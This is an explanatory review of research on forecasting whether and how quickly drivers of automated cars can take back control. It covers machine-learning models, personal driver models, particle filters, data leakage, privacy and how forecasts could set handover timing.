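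The gap between accuracy and F1 widens as bad takeovers become rarer. Suppose only one takeover in 100 goes badly, and the forest still catches the same share of bad takeovers and raises false alarms at the same rate. In 10,000 takeovers, it would catch 36 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 830 false alarms. Its accuracy would rise to 91%, but only 4% of its warnings would be correct, and its F1 for bad takeovers would fall to about 7%. How much those false alarms matter depends on what the car does with a warning.

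### What the program has to predict

The neural network in *DeepTake* (2020) uses data from the ten seconds before a takeover request to predict whether the driver will take over, how soon, and how well. Its inputs include gaze, heart rate, skin conductance, the side task, data from the car, and questionnaires on stress and workload. The results come from 17 young adults in a simulator, who each experienced 45 situations in about an hour.

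| Forecast | Categories | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Accuracy of the best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Takes over or does not | 96% | 0.93 | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 0.87 | 73% |
| Quality | Three bands of sideways movement | 83% | 0.78 | 82% |

The network beat its rivals by a wide margin on takeover time but only narrowly on quality. Its time categories are also broad. A car at 100 km/h travels 97 metres in the time between the middle category's lower and upper limits, so even a correct forecast may not help much in setting a time budget. With five categories instead of three, accuracy fell to 77%. The models by Liang, Kästle and colleagues predicted takeover time in seconds, with an average error of 0.88 seconds.

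The figure for intention is hard to apply to a real car. In 18 of the 45 situations the alarm was false, so a driver who did nothing may have judged the road correctly. In nine others there was a hazard but no alarm. The experimenters also timed takeovers until drivers pressed two buttons on the steering wheel, not until their first deliberate steering or pedal input. Finally, the network's test set was 15% of the data, which amounts to two or three people if each person's data stayed together, as the *DeepTake* team intended.

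Other researchers have chosen different targets. *DeepTake* describes a network by Deo and Trivedi that estimates readiness from video of the driver's gaze, hands, pose and feet, with an average error of 0.449 on a five-point scale. The correct answers were ratings by people who had watched the video, so the network was trained to match their judgments, which may be wrong. *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, by Kim and Jo, uses a random forest to predict which drivers need more than four seconds, a figure the paper cites from UN Regulation No. 157. Predicting this is more useful for safety than predicting the average driver's time.

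### Which signals predict a takeover

The studies differ on how much data gives the best forecasts. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes an experiment in which 32 people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. Forecasts were best with 9 to 14 seconds of data from before the takeover. The random forest did best with 11 seconds, whereas Du's random forest did best with three.

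The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Du's F1 score with three seconds of data was not significantly better than with 11 to 20 seconds. Different signals also need different lengths of recording. Pupils react quickly to mental effort, but at a heart rate of 70 beats a minute, three seconds contain only three or four heartbeats, too few to show how much the rhythm varies. Du and colleagues suggest using a separate window for each signal in future work.

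Both teams found that skin conductance contributed most to the forecast, but this does not mean a car needs to measure it. Du and colleagues also trained the random forest on parts of their data.

| Signals available | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 75.8% | 61.1% |
| Eyes, heart and skin only | 77.0% | 56.3% |
| Situation and eyes | 81.8% | 61.5% |
| All | 84.3% | 64.0% |

The three facts about the situation alone gave an F1 score within three points of that from the full set of inputs. Adding heart rate and skin conductance to a random forest that already used the situation and eye data raised each score by only 2.5 points. To measure them, the researchers put electrodes on each driver's foot and a clip on the ear lobe, which few car owners would tolerate in everyday driving.

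A model can predict takeovers well without body sensors. According to Du and colleagues, Gold and colleagues fitted regression models in 2018 to 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments. The inputs were the time budget, traffic density, side task, lane, the driver's age and how many takeovers the driver had already done. The models accurately predicted takeover time, time to collision and the probability of a crash in 729 takeovers from five other experiments. This is a harder test than holding back some participants from the same experiment, because the scenarios can differ as well as the people.

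Newer work also suggests that the situation matters. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), people in a simulator took over for either a pedestrian or a crash ahead while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. From their first input, drivers took about 15.1 seconds to get clear of the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the crash. The side tasks changed these times by less than a second, which was not statistically significant. Some of the difference between the two situations may be unrelated to the driver's readiness, since a moving pedestrian can take longer to get past than a stationary wreck. The side tasks also left the driver's hands and eyes free, unlike using a phone.

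Wang and colleagues used their simulator experiment with mental side tasks to examine how body signals might be connected to takeovers. They found only weak, indirect links, through trust and workload. More eye activity went with more trust (a standardised effect of 0.29), and more trust went with a longer takeover time (0.137). Multiplying the two gives 0.04, and adding the route through workload brings the total to 0.056. An increase of one standard deviation in eye activity therefore went with an increase of about a twentieth of a standard deviation in takeover time.

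This weak link seems to conflict with Du's random forest, where skin conductance and gaze were among the best predictors. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues averaged the signals over two minutes and looked for linear relationships, which would hide a sudden rise just before the request. A forest can use that rise in combination with other signals. Wang and colleagues also found that skin conductance depended more on the individual driver than any other measure did, so the same reading may mean different things in different people.

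### Real roads and unfamiliar conditions

Du's forest received a summary of each window that left out the order of events within it. More recent networks follow the signals over time, and *Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which this improved accuracy. It also cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which prediction models often failed with new scenarios or groups of drivers. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) adds that most such models do not update during use, so an unusual response in the first seconds of a takeover can make their predictions inaccurate.

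*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines synchronised video of the road and the driver with data from the car, for people using Level 2 assistance on ordinary roads. It contains 1,793 takeovers by 150 drivers in 162 hours of driving. The researchers tested a range of programs in two ways. In one test, the programs had access to steering and pedal inputs, and could recognise a takeover from the driver's first movements. In the other, the researchers withheld all such inputs and ended each recording before the takeover began. Every program then scored close to chance, including those that had done best at recognising takeovers.

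A program that receives the brake signal just before the assistance switches off can appear to forecast a takeover when it is detecting one that has already begun.

This result does not refute the simulator studies, because the programs had to predict when a Level 2 driver would decide to take over, not how a Level 3 driver would respond to a request. The recordings also lacked heart rate, skin conductance and precise eye-tracking, which Wang, Li and colleagues suggest adding as one way to improve the forecasts. Still, the result shows that cabin video and signals from the car, the easiest data for a carmaker to collect, may be of little use for predicting a takeover a few seconds ahead.

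### Predicting posture with Driver-WM

A forecast of "bad takeover" doesn't specify whether the driver will respond late or brake too hard. Chi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with takeover time in *Driver-WM*. Two drivers with the same predicted time may regain control differently, one smoothly and the other with hesitation or overcorrection. Driver-WM therefore predicts the driver's posture instead of a score. It is a *world model*, a program that predicts step by step how a scene will develop. Most world models for driving predict the road rather than the driver.

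The program has two streams of data, one from a camera in the cabin and one from three cameras facing the road. An existing vision-language model turns each video frame into 2,048 numbers, and the program averages the three road views into one set. At each step it makes a first guess at the driver's next state from the current state alone. It also produces a summary of the recent traffic. A *gate* then sets how much of that summary to mix in:

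next driver state = (1 − *g*) × first guess + *g* × traffic summary

The program calculates the gate *g* from the current traffic, with a separate value between 0 and 1 for each of the 2,048 numbers. If the first guess for one number is 0.2 and the traffic summary is 0.8, a gate of 0.1 gives 0.26, so the traffic has little effect, while a gate of 0.5 gives 0.5, midway between the two. In principle, a lorry braking ahead can change the predicted posture a great deal and an empty road very little. The predicted driver has no effect on the traffic in the model. A final component converts the driver's state into the positions of 136 points on the body, face and hands.

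#### The test and its results

Chi and colleagues used three-second clips of ten frames each from AIDE, a collection of recordings from real driving. The program received the first five frames, covering a second and a half, and predicted the other five, using each prediction to make the next. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual points, in an image 1,920 pixels wide.

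| Method | All 609 test clips | 60 clips with most movement | Last frame of those 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last pose | 52.9 | 139.2 | 178.6 |
| Predict one unchanging pose from averaged video | 68.5 | 134.6 | – |
| Driver-WM trained without road video | 71.7 | 136.9 | – |
| Driver-WM | 71.5 | 138.0 | 155.8 |

Copying the last pose worked best overall because most drivers hardly move in a second and a half. It put 86% of the points within 110 pixels of their true position, compared with 72% for Driver-WM. In the clips with the most movement, the two methods had nearly the same average error, but by the last frame Driver-WM's error was 13% lower. Step-by-step prediction ought to help at that point, because a copied pose becomes more outdated with each frame.

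However, Chi and colleagues chose those 60 clips by how much the driver later moved, which a car could not know in advance. The method that predicted one unchanging pose also had the lowest average error on them. They explain that an average pose limits the penalty when the driver could move in different ways, and that a fixed pose cannot show how a movement unfolds. Both points are fair, but the evidence for Driver-WM's advantage still comes only from the later frames of 60 clips.

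The road video contributed little to the predicted posture. Training the program without it changed the average error by only 0.2 pixels, but removing it from the finished program raised the last-frame error on the 60 clips from 155.8 to 164.5 pixels. The finished program therefore uses the road video, though a program trained without it might have learned to predict posture about as well. Even when Chi and colleagues trained and tested a version with the actual future traffic, which no car could have, the last-frame error fell only to 152.2 pixels.

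Driver-WM was better at labelling the driver's behaviour and emotion and the surrounding traffic. Its F1 scores, averaged over the categories, were 68% for seven kinds of behaviour, 73% for five emotions and 90% for three kinds of traffic. Without the road video, the score for emotion fell to 64%, but the score for behaviour rose to 71%.

Chi and colleagues also used the program's output to rank the clips by how likely the driver was to move a lot. They scored the ranking by precision averaged over different levels of recall, on which a random order would get about 0.10. Ranking by predicted movement alone scored 0.136. Adding the labels for behaviour and emotion and a measure of the program's uncertainty raised the score to 0.179, a statistically significant gain. When the cut-off was set to give false alarms on one in ten of the calmer clips, the combined ranking identified 13 of the 60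 high-movement clips, compared with 10 for movement alone and about six for chance.

These results suggest that the program can forecast body movement over the next 1.5 seconds and pick out the drivers about to move somewhat better than chance. An average takeover takes longer than that, however, and Chi and colleagues did not measure takeovers. Wang, Li and colleagues note that AIDE does not focus on transitions of control. Chi and colleagues also kept AIDE's official division into training and test clips, which allows the same driver to appear in both, so the program may do worse with drivers it was not trained on. A more direct test would run the program on video from just before takeover requests and check whether the predicted postures distinguish drivers who respond quickly from those who respond late.

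## Fitting the model to one person

A program trained on many drivers makes the same forecast for two people who look the same to its sensors. Before the alert sounds, a personal model should distinguish the driver in the motorway scene who braked after 2.7 seconds from the one who needed seven.

Drivers differ in ways that last from seconds to years. *Stable traits*, such as age, professional training or a cautious driving style, change over years. A *personal baseline* is what is normal for one person's body, such as a resting heart rate of 55 beats a minute. The car needs the baseline to interpret a reading, because 75 beats a minute may mean excitement in one driver and rest in another, but the baseline does not show whether the driver is ready. *Momentary state* is what the driver knows, feels and is doing now, which can change within seconds. A questionnaire can supply the traits and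 a few hours of recording can supply the baseline, but the car has to keep re-estimating the momentary state.

Researchers who write about a *driver digital twin* want all of this in one model. In engineering, a digital twin is a computer copy of a particular machine, such as one jet engine, updated with sensor readings. A driver digital twin would copy one person's lasting personality and ability as well as the present state of their body, and would change as the person does. It is more an aim than an existing product. Two experiments from 2026 each cover one part, the first by re-estimating momentary state and the second by learning personal baselines.

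### A simulated driver with adjustable limits

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun and colleagues, April 2026) presents a simulated driver for the first seconds after a takeover. Like Jokinen's model, it learns to drive by trial and error within human limits, in this case three.

*Perceptual noise* makes the simulated driver misjudge the distance to other vehicles, with larger errors at greater distances. One number sets the typical error for vehicles close to the car and can be at most 1 metre. Another sets the typical error for vehicles 150 metres away or more and can be at most 5 metres. If these are 0.5 and 3 metres, the typical error for a vehicle 50 metres away is 1.1 metres.

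*Sensitivity to approaching objects* is a penalty that grows as a collision gets closer in time:

penalty = *c* × tanh(1 ÷ time to collision)

Tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. With *c* at its maximum of 10, the driver loses 2.0 points per step when a collision is five seconds away and 4.6 points when it is two seconds away. A driver with a high *c* therefore learns to brake early, while a driver whose *c* is zero reacts only to the prospect of the crash itself.

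*Action delay* is the time between a decision and its effect on the steering or pedals, from zero to two seconds.

Sun and colleagues first trained the driver without these limits for 50 million steps of a tenth of a second, then for another 50 million with limits that changed at random every half-second. The four numbers are among the inputs to the trained network, so a single network can imitate many drivers. If the delay goes up from 0.2 seconds to one second, the network drives like a person who reacts more slowly, without retraining. This makes it practical to search for the numbers that fit a real driver.

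### How the particle filter works

The car cannot measure these numbers, so it infers them from how the person drives. A *particle filter* does this by keeping many guesses at once and favouring those that fit the evidence. Each guess, or particle, is a complete set of the four numbers.

1. The filter starts with 20 guesses spread across the possible values.
2. It shifts each guess slightly at random, because the driver's state may have changed.
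3. For each guess, it places a simulated car where the real one was half a second ago and lets a simulated driver with those limits drive it up to the present.
4. It compares each simulated path with the real one and gives more weight to the guesses that match better.
5. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the unlikely ones and copies the likely ones.
6. It averages the guesses according to their weights and runs the simulated driver three seconds into the future to see whether the car hits anything.

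The filter then goes back to step 2 with the next tenth of a second of driving.

In a simplified example, only the delay is unknown, and there are three guesses with equal weight. A hazard appears at the start of the half-second, and the driver responds by braking at 8 metres per second squared. By the end, the car is ½ × 8 × (0.5 − delay)² metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. The real car is 0.40 metres behind, and the filter allows for a typical error of 0.2 metres.

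| Guess at the delay | Simulated loss of distance | Difference from the real car | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.24 m | 29% |
| 0.2 s | 0.36 m | 0.04 m | 59% |
| 0.4 s | 0.04 m | 0.36 m | 12% |

The weighted average is 0.19 seconds, so the filter would use that delay for its forecast.

In a half-second window of driving, nothing the simulated driver decides reaches the controls before the window ends if the delay is 0.8 or 1.8 seconds. Both delays would seem to fit equally well, unless the simulation also includes the driver's earlier commands. Different limits can also produce the same path. A late, gentle response to a slower car could come from a long delay or from low sensitivity to approaching objects.

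The filter also fits the model to a single takeover more than to a person. Each participant in the experiment took over 32 times, but Sun and colleagues describe no step that carries a driver's estimates from one takeover to the next. They therefore did not test whether a driver's first 31 takeovers help to predict the last.

### Warnings before a collision

The 41 participants, aged 20 to 35, sat in the cabin of a production car inside a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. An alert gave them four to ten seconds' notice of roadworks in their lane. Pressing the brake switched off the automation, and they then had to slow down and move right into slower traffic.

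This produced 1,312 takeovers. Because the forecasts take a lot of computing, Sun and colleagues scored only 200, chosen at random from the takeovers that ended in a collision. Those 200 were 57.3% of all collisions, so about 350 takeovers, or 27%, must have ended in a collision.

The team compared the adaptive model with two simpler forecasts. In one, every vehicle kept its speed and direction. The other used the same kind of simulated driver without the cognitive parameters.

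| Method | Warned at least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Same kind of model without cognitive parameters | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The adaptive model warned of 161 of the 200 collisions at least a second in advance, while the version without cognitive parameters did so for 24. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. This is probably because a simulated driver with perfect perception and no delay usually avoids the crash, so a forecast based on that driver shows no collision until one is almost inevitable.

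However, neither comparison method used fixed cognitive parameters. A simulated driver with an average person's noise, sensitivity and delay might have predicted many of the same collisions without a particle filter. The experiment shows that modelling human limits improves the forecast, but not how much of the improvement comes from updating the parameters for the individual driver.

A more serious problem is that every scored takeover ended in a collision, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. A program that warned constantly would have scored 100%. If the adaptive model also warned in 30% of safe takeovers, about half of its warnings in this experiment would be false, and the share would be far higher on real roads, where collisions are rare. The scoring also set no limit on how early a warning could come. A warning six seconds before the impact counted as a success, even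 though the model had predicted a collision within three seconds.

In one episode, a driver braked about a second after the alert, changed lanes and hit a car coming up from behind. The model warned 2.6 seconds before the impact, 0.8 seconds earlier than the version without cognitive parameters. At about the same time, its estimates of close-range noise and delay began to rise, which is consistent with the driver misjudging the car behind. But the filter sets these estimates to whatever values reproduce the car's path, so any kind of mistake may appear as noise or delay.

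#### Checking the numbers against the eyes

To test whether the parameters reflect something real about the driver, Sun and colleagues compared them with eye-tracking data. They marked the periods when a parameter was in its top tenth for that session and the periods when the driver's eye movements were unusual, then counted the overlaps. On average, more than 75% of the high-noise periods overlapped with unusual eye movements, as did about 66% of the periods of high sensitivity to approaching objects.

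The team counted any overlap as agreement, however brief, and defined "unusual" broadly. For example, gaze spread counted as unusual when it was in its lowest tenth or highest quarter, which together cover 35% of the time. Many of the overlaps could therefore be coincidences, and the team reports no comparison with periods placed at random. About half of the unusual eye movements linked to noise had no matching rise in the noise parameters. The team did not check action delay against the eye data.

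#### What a car could do with the forecast

The filter needs half a second of the person's own driving, so it can start only after the takeover. That is too late to help the car choose when to ask the driver to take over, but it could help the car decide how much support to give afterwards. Sun and colleagues suggest that the automation stay on briefly or prepare the brakes when the estimated delay grows, and that the car use a simpler display and larger safety margins when perceptual noise grows. They have not yet tested such support, and a car would have to run the simulations fast enough to provide it in time.

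### Personal models of four drivers

In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise a driver's awareness before any takeover. Four men supervised a Level 2 car on public highways while wearing a wristband that recorded skin conductance, heart rate, pulse, skin temperature and arm movement. A co-pilot directed 16 scenarios, which varied factors such as whether the driver looked at the road and held the wheel.

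The team cut each recording into 30-second windows, starting a new one every three seconds. They converted the signals in each window into images and used an image-recognition network to classify the driver's awareness as one of four levels. Models trained and tested on a single driver were right 92.68% of the time, while models trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth averaged 54%.

The pooled figure is for a driver the model was not trained on. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues also tested each pooled model on the three drivers in its training data, and it did much better.

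| Driver | Personal model | Pooled models that included this driver (average) | Pooled model without this driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 82.6% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 84.7% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 88.1% | 57.1% |
| 4 | 96.5% | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Average | 92.7% | 85.3% | 53.8% |

Most of the 39-point gap therefore depends on whether the program has trained on any of the driver's data. Removing the other people's data adds only about seven points.

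#### Why overlapping windows flatter the result

Both of the higher averages are probably inflated by *data leakage*, in which information from the test data gets into the training. The team randomly assigned 70% of each driver's windows to training and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. But one window may run from 0 to 30 seconds and the next from 3 to 33, so a test window can share 27 seconds of recording with a training window.

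The chance that a typical test window has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set is about 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). That neighbour is nine-tenths identical to the test window and usually has the same label, because a driver's state rarely changes within three seconds. The program can therefore get the right answer by matching the window to its neighbour, without learning what low awareness looks like in that person.

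The 54% has no such leak, because the model was not trained on the tested driver's recordings. The difference between 92.68% and 54% therefore reflects both the benefit of a personal model and the benefit of testing on data very similar to the training data. For a fairer test, the team could train each model on one part of a drive and test it on a later part, with a gap of at least 30 seconds between them. Testing on another day would be better still, but each driver took part in only one session, so the data cannot show whether a model fitted on one day would work on another.

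The pooled models' results may also understate how well general models can perform. They were trained on only three people, and a model trained on 300 might do much better with a new driver. Still, the pooled models were unreliable in a way that matters for safety. They recognised 96% of the windows with the lowest awareness in one driver, but only 49% in another.

Kim and Jo avoided this kind of leak in their simulator study of slow takeovers by always testing their random forest on a driver whose data it had not been trained on. On 78 takeovers by 26 drivers, its accuracy was 77% and its F1 score was 0.65. These figures are a better guide to how a car would perform with a new owner than 92.68% is. They are still slightly inflated, because Kim and Jo used the same test results to pick the best of 21 sets of inputs. With all the inputs, accuracy was 67%, about the same as always predicting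 a fast takeover.

Even an accurate awareness label does not give a takeover time. The labels from Puertas-Ramirez's program may also partly reflect where the driver's hands were, because the wristband measured arm movement and the driver held the wheel in only some scenarios.

### Does it help to know who is driving?

In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) tested whether drivers' traits predict takeover time. They apparently used the same 57-driver simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology that Liang, Kästle and colleagues analysed. Questionnaires covered 13 characteristics, including age, annual mileage, trust, attitude to risk, and whether the person took over anxiously or recklessly. The researchers used drivers' own ratings after each takeover to measure *perceived spare capacity*,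 which is capability minus the demands of the task.

| What the program knew | Variation in takeover time explained (R²) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 characteristics | 1% | 1.00 s |
| Perceived spare capacity | 13% | 0.94 s |
| Both | 14% | 0.94 s |

Adding the 13 characteristics to a driver's spare capacity did not significantly improve the program's accuracy. Liang and colleagues divided the 479 takeovers at random into training and test data, so most drivers appeared in both. The program could therefore have used the 13 answers to identify a driver and predict that person's usual time, but it explained only 1% of the variation. This suggests that times varied much more between one person's takeovers than between people, although the program may have missed a pattern.

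Traits may still matter indirectly. The same characteristics explained 20% of the variation in spare capacity, and 39% when combined with traffic density and the side task. An anxious driver may find a takeover more demanding and so take longer.

Kim and Jo point out, however, that a car cannot know a driver's ratings of spare capacity before the request. Even with those ratings, the error of 0.94 seconds amounts to 26 metres of travel at 100 km/h. When Liang and colleagues averaged the times of everyone with the same spare capacity, the averages fell almost on a straight line (R² = 0.96). That line fits groups well but does little to predict when a given driver will act.

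Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*. At the University of Leeds, they analysed 105 takeovers by 33 drivers of a simulated Level 2 car, some with only three or four seconds before a collision. The strongest predictor of reaction time was advanced driver training, such as police and ambulance drivers receive. A blink-based measure of fatigue came second, but driving experience and age also ranked above most measures of gaze. The average error in predicted reaction time was 0.28 seconds.

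The choice of participants may explain much of the disagreement. The Leeds team deliberately recruited 12 people with advanced training, who may differ from ordinary drivers far more than ordinary drivers differ from one another. They also do not say whether they kept each person's takeovers together when they divided the data, so the program may have partly recognised individuals. They describe the results as preliminary and did not set out to build a model that works for new drivers.

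The time available may matter too. In Tan and Zhang's small experiment with planned motorway exits, drivers' own earlier takeovers predicted their later ones better than other people's takeovers did. Those drivers had up to a minute in which to follow their habits, whereas the drivers in Delft had seven seconds.

Knowing a driver's average takeover time may only slightly improve predictions of how long that driver will take in an urgent takeover. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, and that each driver's own times vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 second. Predicting an unknown driver's time from the average for all drivers would give a typical error of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12 seconds. Using that driver's true average instead would reduce the error only to 1 second. Reducing it further would require predicting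 the driver's momentary state.

### A threshold for readiness

Even with a good estimate of a driver's state, the car needs a threshold for deciding whether the driver is ready to take over. Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues (2024) propose a way to set it in *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation*. They use an evidence accumulation model, in which the driver responds to a takeover request when the total evidence reaches 1. Readiness is the evidence the driver already has when the request comes, which the model calculates from eye movements and other signs.

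The driver is ready enough if the chance of responding within the time budget is at least 99%, a figure that the team takes from a car-safety standard. If the driver gathers *μ* units of evidence a second on average, with a variability of *σ*, and has *t* seconds, then

minimum readiness = 1 − (*μt* − 2.33 × *σ*√*t*)

The term in brackets is the amount of evidence the driver will gather in at least 99% of cases. With invented values of 0.3 for *μ* and 0.1 for *σ*, a driver with three seconds needs a readiness of 0.50, and one with four seconds needs 0.27. A driver who gathers evidence more slowly, at 0.2 units a second, needs 0.80 to be equally safe with three seconds. A single threshold for everyone would therefore miss some slow drivers who are not ready or disturb many quick drivers unnecessarily.

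Gonçalves and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to individual drivers. It allows for random variation between responses, but it gives each eye measure the same weight for every driver. They fitted it to 56 emergencies, two from each of 28 drivers of a simulated Level 2 car. It predicted with 88.5% accuracy whether the driver would crash, but its F1 score was only 0.452 because it missed many of the crashes. These figures come from the same emergencies they used to fit it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They intend it for designers rather than for use in a moving car, and it needs refitting for each new scenario.

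### New drivers and changing drivers

A car has no data about a new owner on the first day. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with a general model and gradually replacing it with a personal one as data come in. Liang and colleagues suggest that traits such as age and experience could also provide a starting value when the car has no better information.

The standard statistical method is to take a weighted average of the two sources. With the invented figures above, the car should give a driver's own average a weight of *n* ÷ (*n* + 4) after *n* takeovers, where 4 is the ratio of the two variances (1² ÷ 0.5²), and give the general average the remaining weight. Suppose the general average is 2.7 seconds and a new driver's takeovers average 4.7 seconds.

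| Takeovers observed | Weight on the driver's own average | Estimate for this driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.7 s |
| 1 | 20% | 3.1 s |
| 4 | 50% | 3.7 s |
| 16 | 80% | 4.3 s |

Urgent takeovers in a Level 3 car may be months apart, so collecting data from 16 of them could take years. The car could record heart rate or gaze on every trip, but those recordings would have no labels showing whether the driver was paying attention. Unless something tests the driver, the car cannot determine whether a slow pulse meant calm attention or daydreaming. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues leave open how much data a useful personal model needs.

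A driver can change within a week, as Large's commuters did. In the experiment by Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues, the order of events was one of the better predictors of reaction time. They call for studies that follow drivers as they get used to automation, which could show whether training and experience still matter after months of use. Until such studies are done, nobody will know how quickly a personal model goes out of date.

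A model can discount old data, but then it has less to learn from. Sun's particle filter, an extreme case, relies so heavily on the last half-second that it can hardly go out of date, but it learns nothing lasting about the driver. The size of the random shifts in step 2 controls this trade-off. Large shifts let the estimates follow a sudden change, while small ones keep a single odd movement of the wheel from changing them too much.

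### Shared cars

A personal model is useful only if the car can identify the driver. When Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues tested each personal model on the other three drivers, its accuracy fell to between 41% and 64%. The average was about 52%, close to the 54% that pooled models achieved for an unfamiliar driver. Using the wrong person's model was therefore about as bad as having no personal data, but a car that misidentified its driver would not lower its confidence to match.

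A key or a phone is weak evidence of who is driving, because people in the same household lend them to one another. Face recognition would be more reliable, but a driver may refuse it. If the car cannot reliably identify the driver, it should return to the general model and its more cautious settings. Rental cars and company pool cars would use the general model most of the time, unless drivers could take their own models from car to car.

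### Privacy

Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues collected their video and body signals under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. They cannot publish the raw recordings because they could not fully anonymize them without damaging the data. Withholding the recordings protects the four drivers' privacy, but it also prevents outsiders from dividing the windows by time and measuring how much the overlap inflated the 92.68%.

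A carmaker would face the same problem with many more people. A record that someone is usually slow to take over could interest an insurer, an employer or a court after a crash. Drivers who expected that might switch off the monitoring or cover the camera, and the car would then collect too little data about them even for a general model.

The carmaker could reduce the risk by keeping the data in the car and storing only the fitted numbers. Sun's simulated driver needs four, and the car could delete them at the end of each trip, but it would then have to fit the model again on every trip. If the car kept them, even four numbers could be sensitive, because a delay that grows over several months may be a sign of an illness the driver has told nobody about.

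## Using a forecast to time the handover

When a Level 3 car predicts that its driver will have to take over, it can request the takeover now, request it later, prepare the driver before the request, or start the fallback manoeuvre. A forecast of how long the driver will take to resume control is useful only if it could change which of these the car does.

Before a motorway exit, the car has all four options. For example, it can dim the screen a minute before the takeover request, or head for a service area if the driver seems too drowsy to drive. When a wreck blocks the lane eight seconds ahead, the car should issue the request immediately, and the forecast is useful only for deciding whether to start slowing down before the driver responds.

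The car should start the fallback manoeuvre when

chance that the driver is late × harm from a late takeover > harm from the fallback manoeuvre

where "late" means not ready by the time the car reaches the hazard. Suppose that half of late takeovers end in a crash, and that stopping in the lane leads to an equally serious crash 1% of the time. The car should then rely on the driver only if the chance of a late takeover is below 2%. These figures are invented, and the real ones would change from minute to minute, because stopping in an empty lane is much safer than stopping in front of a lorry.

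### Two drivers with different takeover times

Suppose that the time a driver needs follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. A driver whose median time is *m* seconds is then ready in 99% of cases after

*m* × e^(2.326 × 0.4) ≈ 2.535 × *m*

A driver with a median of two seconds needs about 5.1 seconds, and one with a median of four seconds needs about 10.1. At 108 km/h, the car travels 152 metres in the shorter time and 304 metres in the longer one.

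If the car does not know which of these two people is driving, and both are equally likely, a budget of 9.1 seconds is enough for 99% of handovers to be on time overall. But the slower driver would be late 2% of the time, and the faster one would get four seconds more than necessary. A perfect personal forecast would solve both problems. If the forecast of the median had an error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, the combined spread would be √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and the car would have to allow the faster driver 6.4 seconds and the slower one 12.8 to make up for its uncertainty about them.

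The next table shows how often each driver would be late. In the first two rows, a hazard appears 90 metres ahead of a car travelling at 108 km/h.

| Time available | Late, median 2 s | Late, median 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s (sudden hazard, car keeps its speed) | 16% | 76% |
| 4.1 s (same hazard, car brakes at 4 m/s²) | 3% | 46% |
| 8 s (wreck in the motorway scene) | 0.03% | 4% |
| 15 s (planned request) | Under 0.01% | 0.05% |

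With three seconds available, both drivers are far above the 2% limit, so the car should start the fallback manoeuvre whoever is driving. With 15 seconds, it can rely on either of them. The forecast changes the decision only when the time available is between about 4.5 and 9.1 seconds, as it is in the motorway scene. There the car can wait for the driver who takes over faster, but should start slowing down if the slower one is at the wheel.

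In a planned handover, the car can also act on the forecast by giving the slower driver the extra five seconds. It cannot do this after a sudden failure, because the distance to the hazard determines how much time is left.

When drivers are awake, a forecast improves the timing of even a planned handover by only a few seconds, and a car could give them all 15 seconds instead. A forecast helps much more when the time drivers need differs by minutes. A Level 4 passenger who has just woken may keep the lane badly for three minutes, so a car that can distinguish sleep from rest could wake one passenger well before the exit and let another keep reading.

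Giving every driver a very long time budget also has drawbacks, although researchers disagree about when they begin. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h, and another in which older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. That preference reflects how the handover felt to them, which is a reasonable basis for timing a handover at a motorway exit but not in an emergency.

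### When most warnings are wrong

A car can also use its driver monitoring system to detect unready drivers before any hazard appears. Suppose 1% of drivers are unready at any given check, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of ready drivers. In 10,000 checks, it would catch 90 of the 100 unready drivers and flag 990 of the 9,900 ready ones, so only about 8% of its 1,080 alerts would be correct.

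For half of its alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of ready drivers. The car could instead wait for two alerts in a row. If the errors were independent, it would then catch 81% of unready drivers and flag 1% of ready ones, and 45% of its alerts would be right. In practice the gain would be smaller, because sunglasses or a low sun that cause one camera error will probably cause another a few seconds later.

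The accuracy the detector needs depends on how the car responds to an alert. If the car leaves a larger gap to the vehicle in front, the driver may not even notice a false alarm. A false alarm that pauses a film is more annoying. If the car stops in its lane, 92% of the stops will endanger people for no reason. The same detector could therefore be accurate enough to adjust the following distance but far too inaccurate to trigger a stop.

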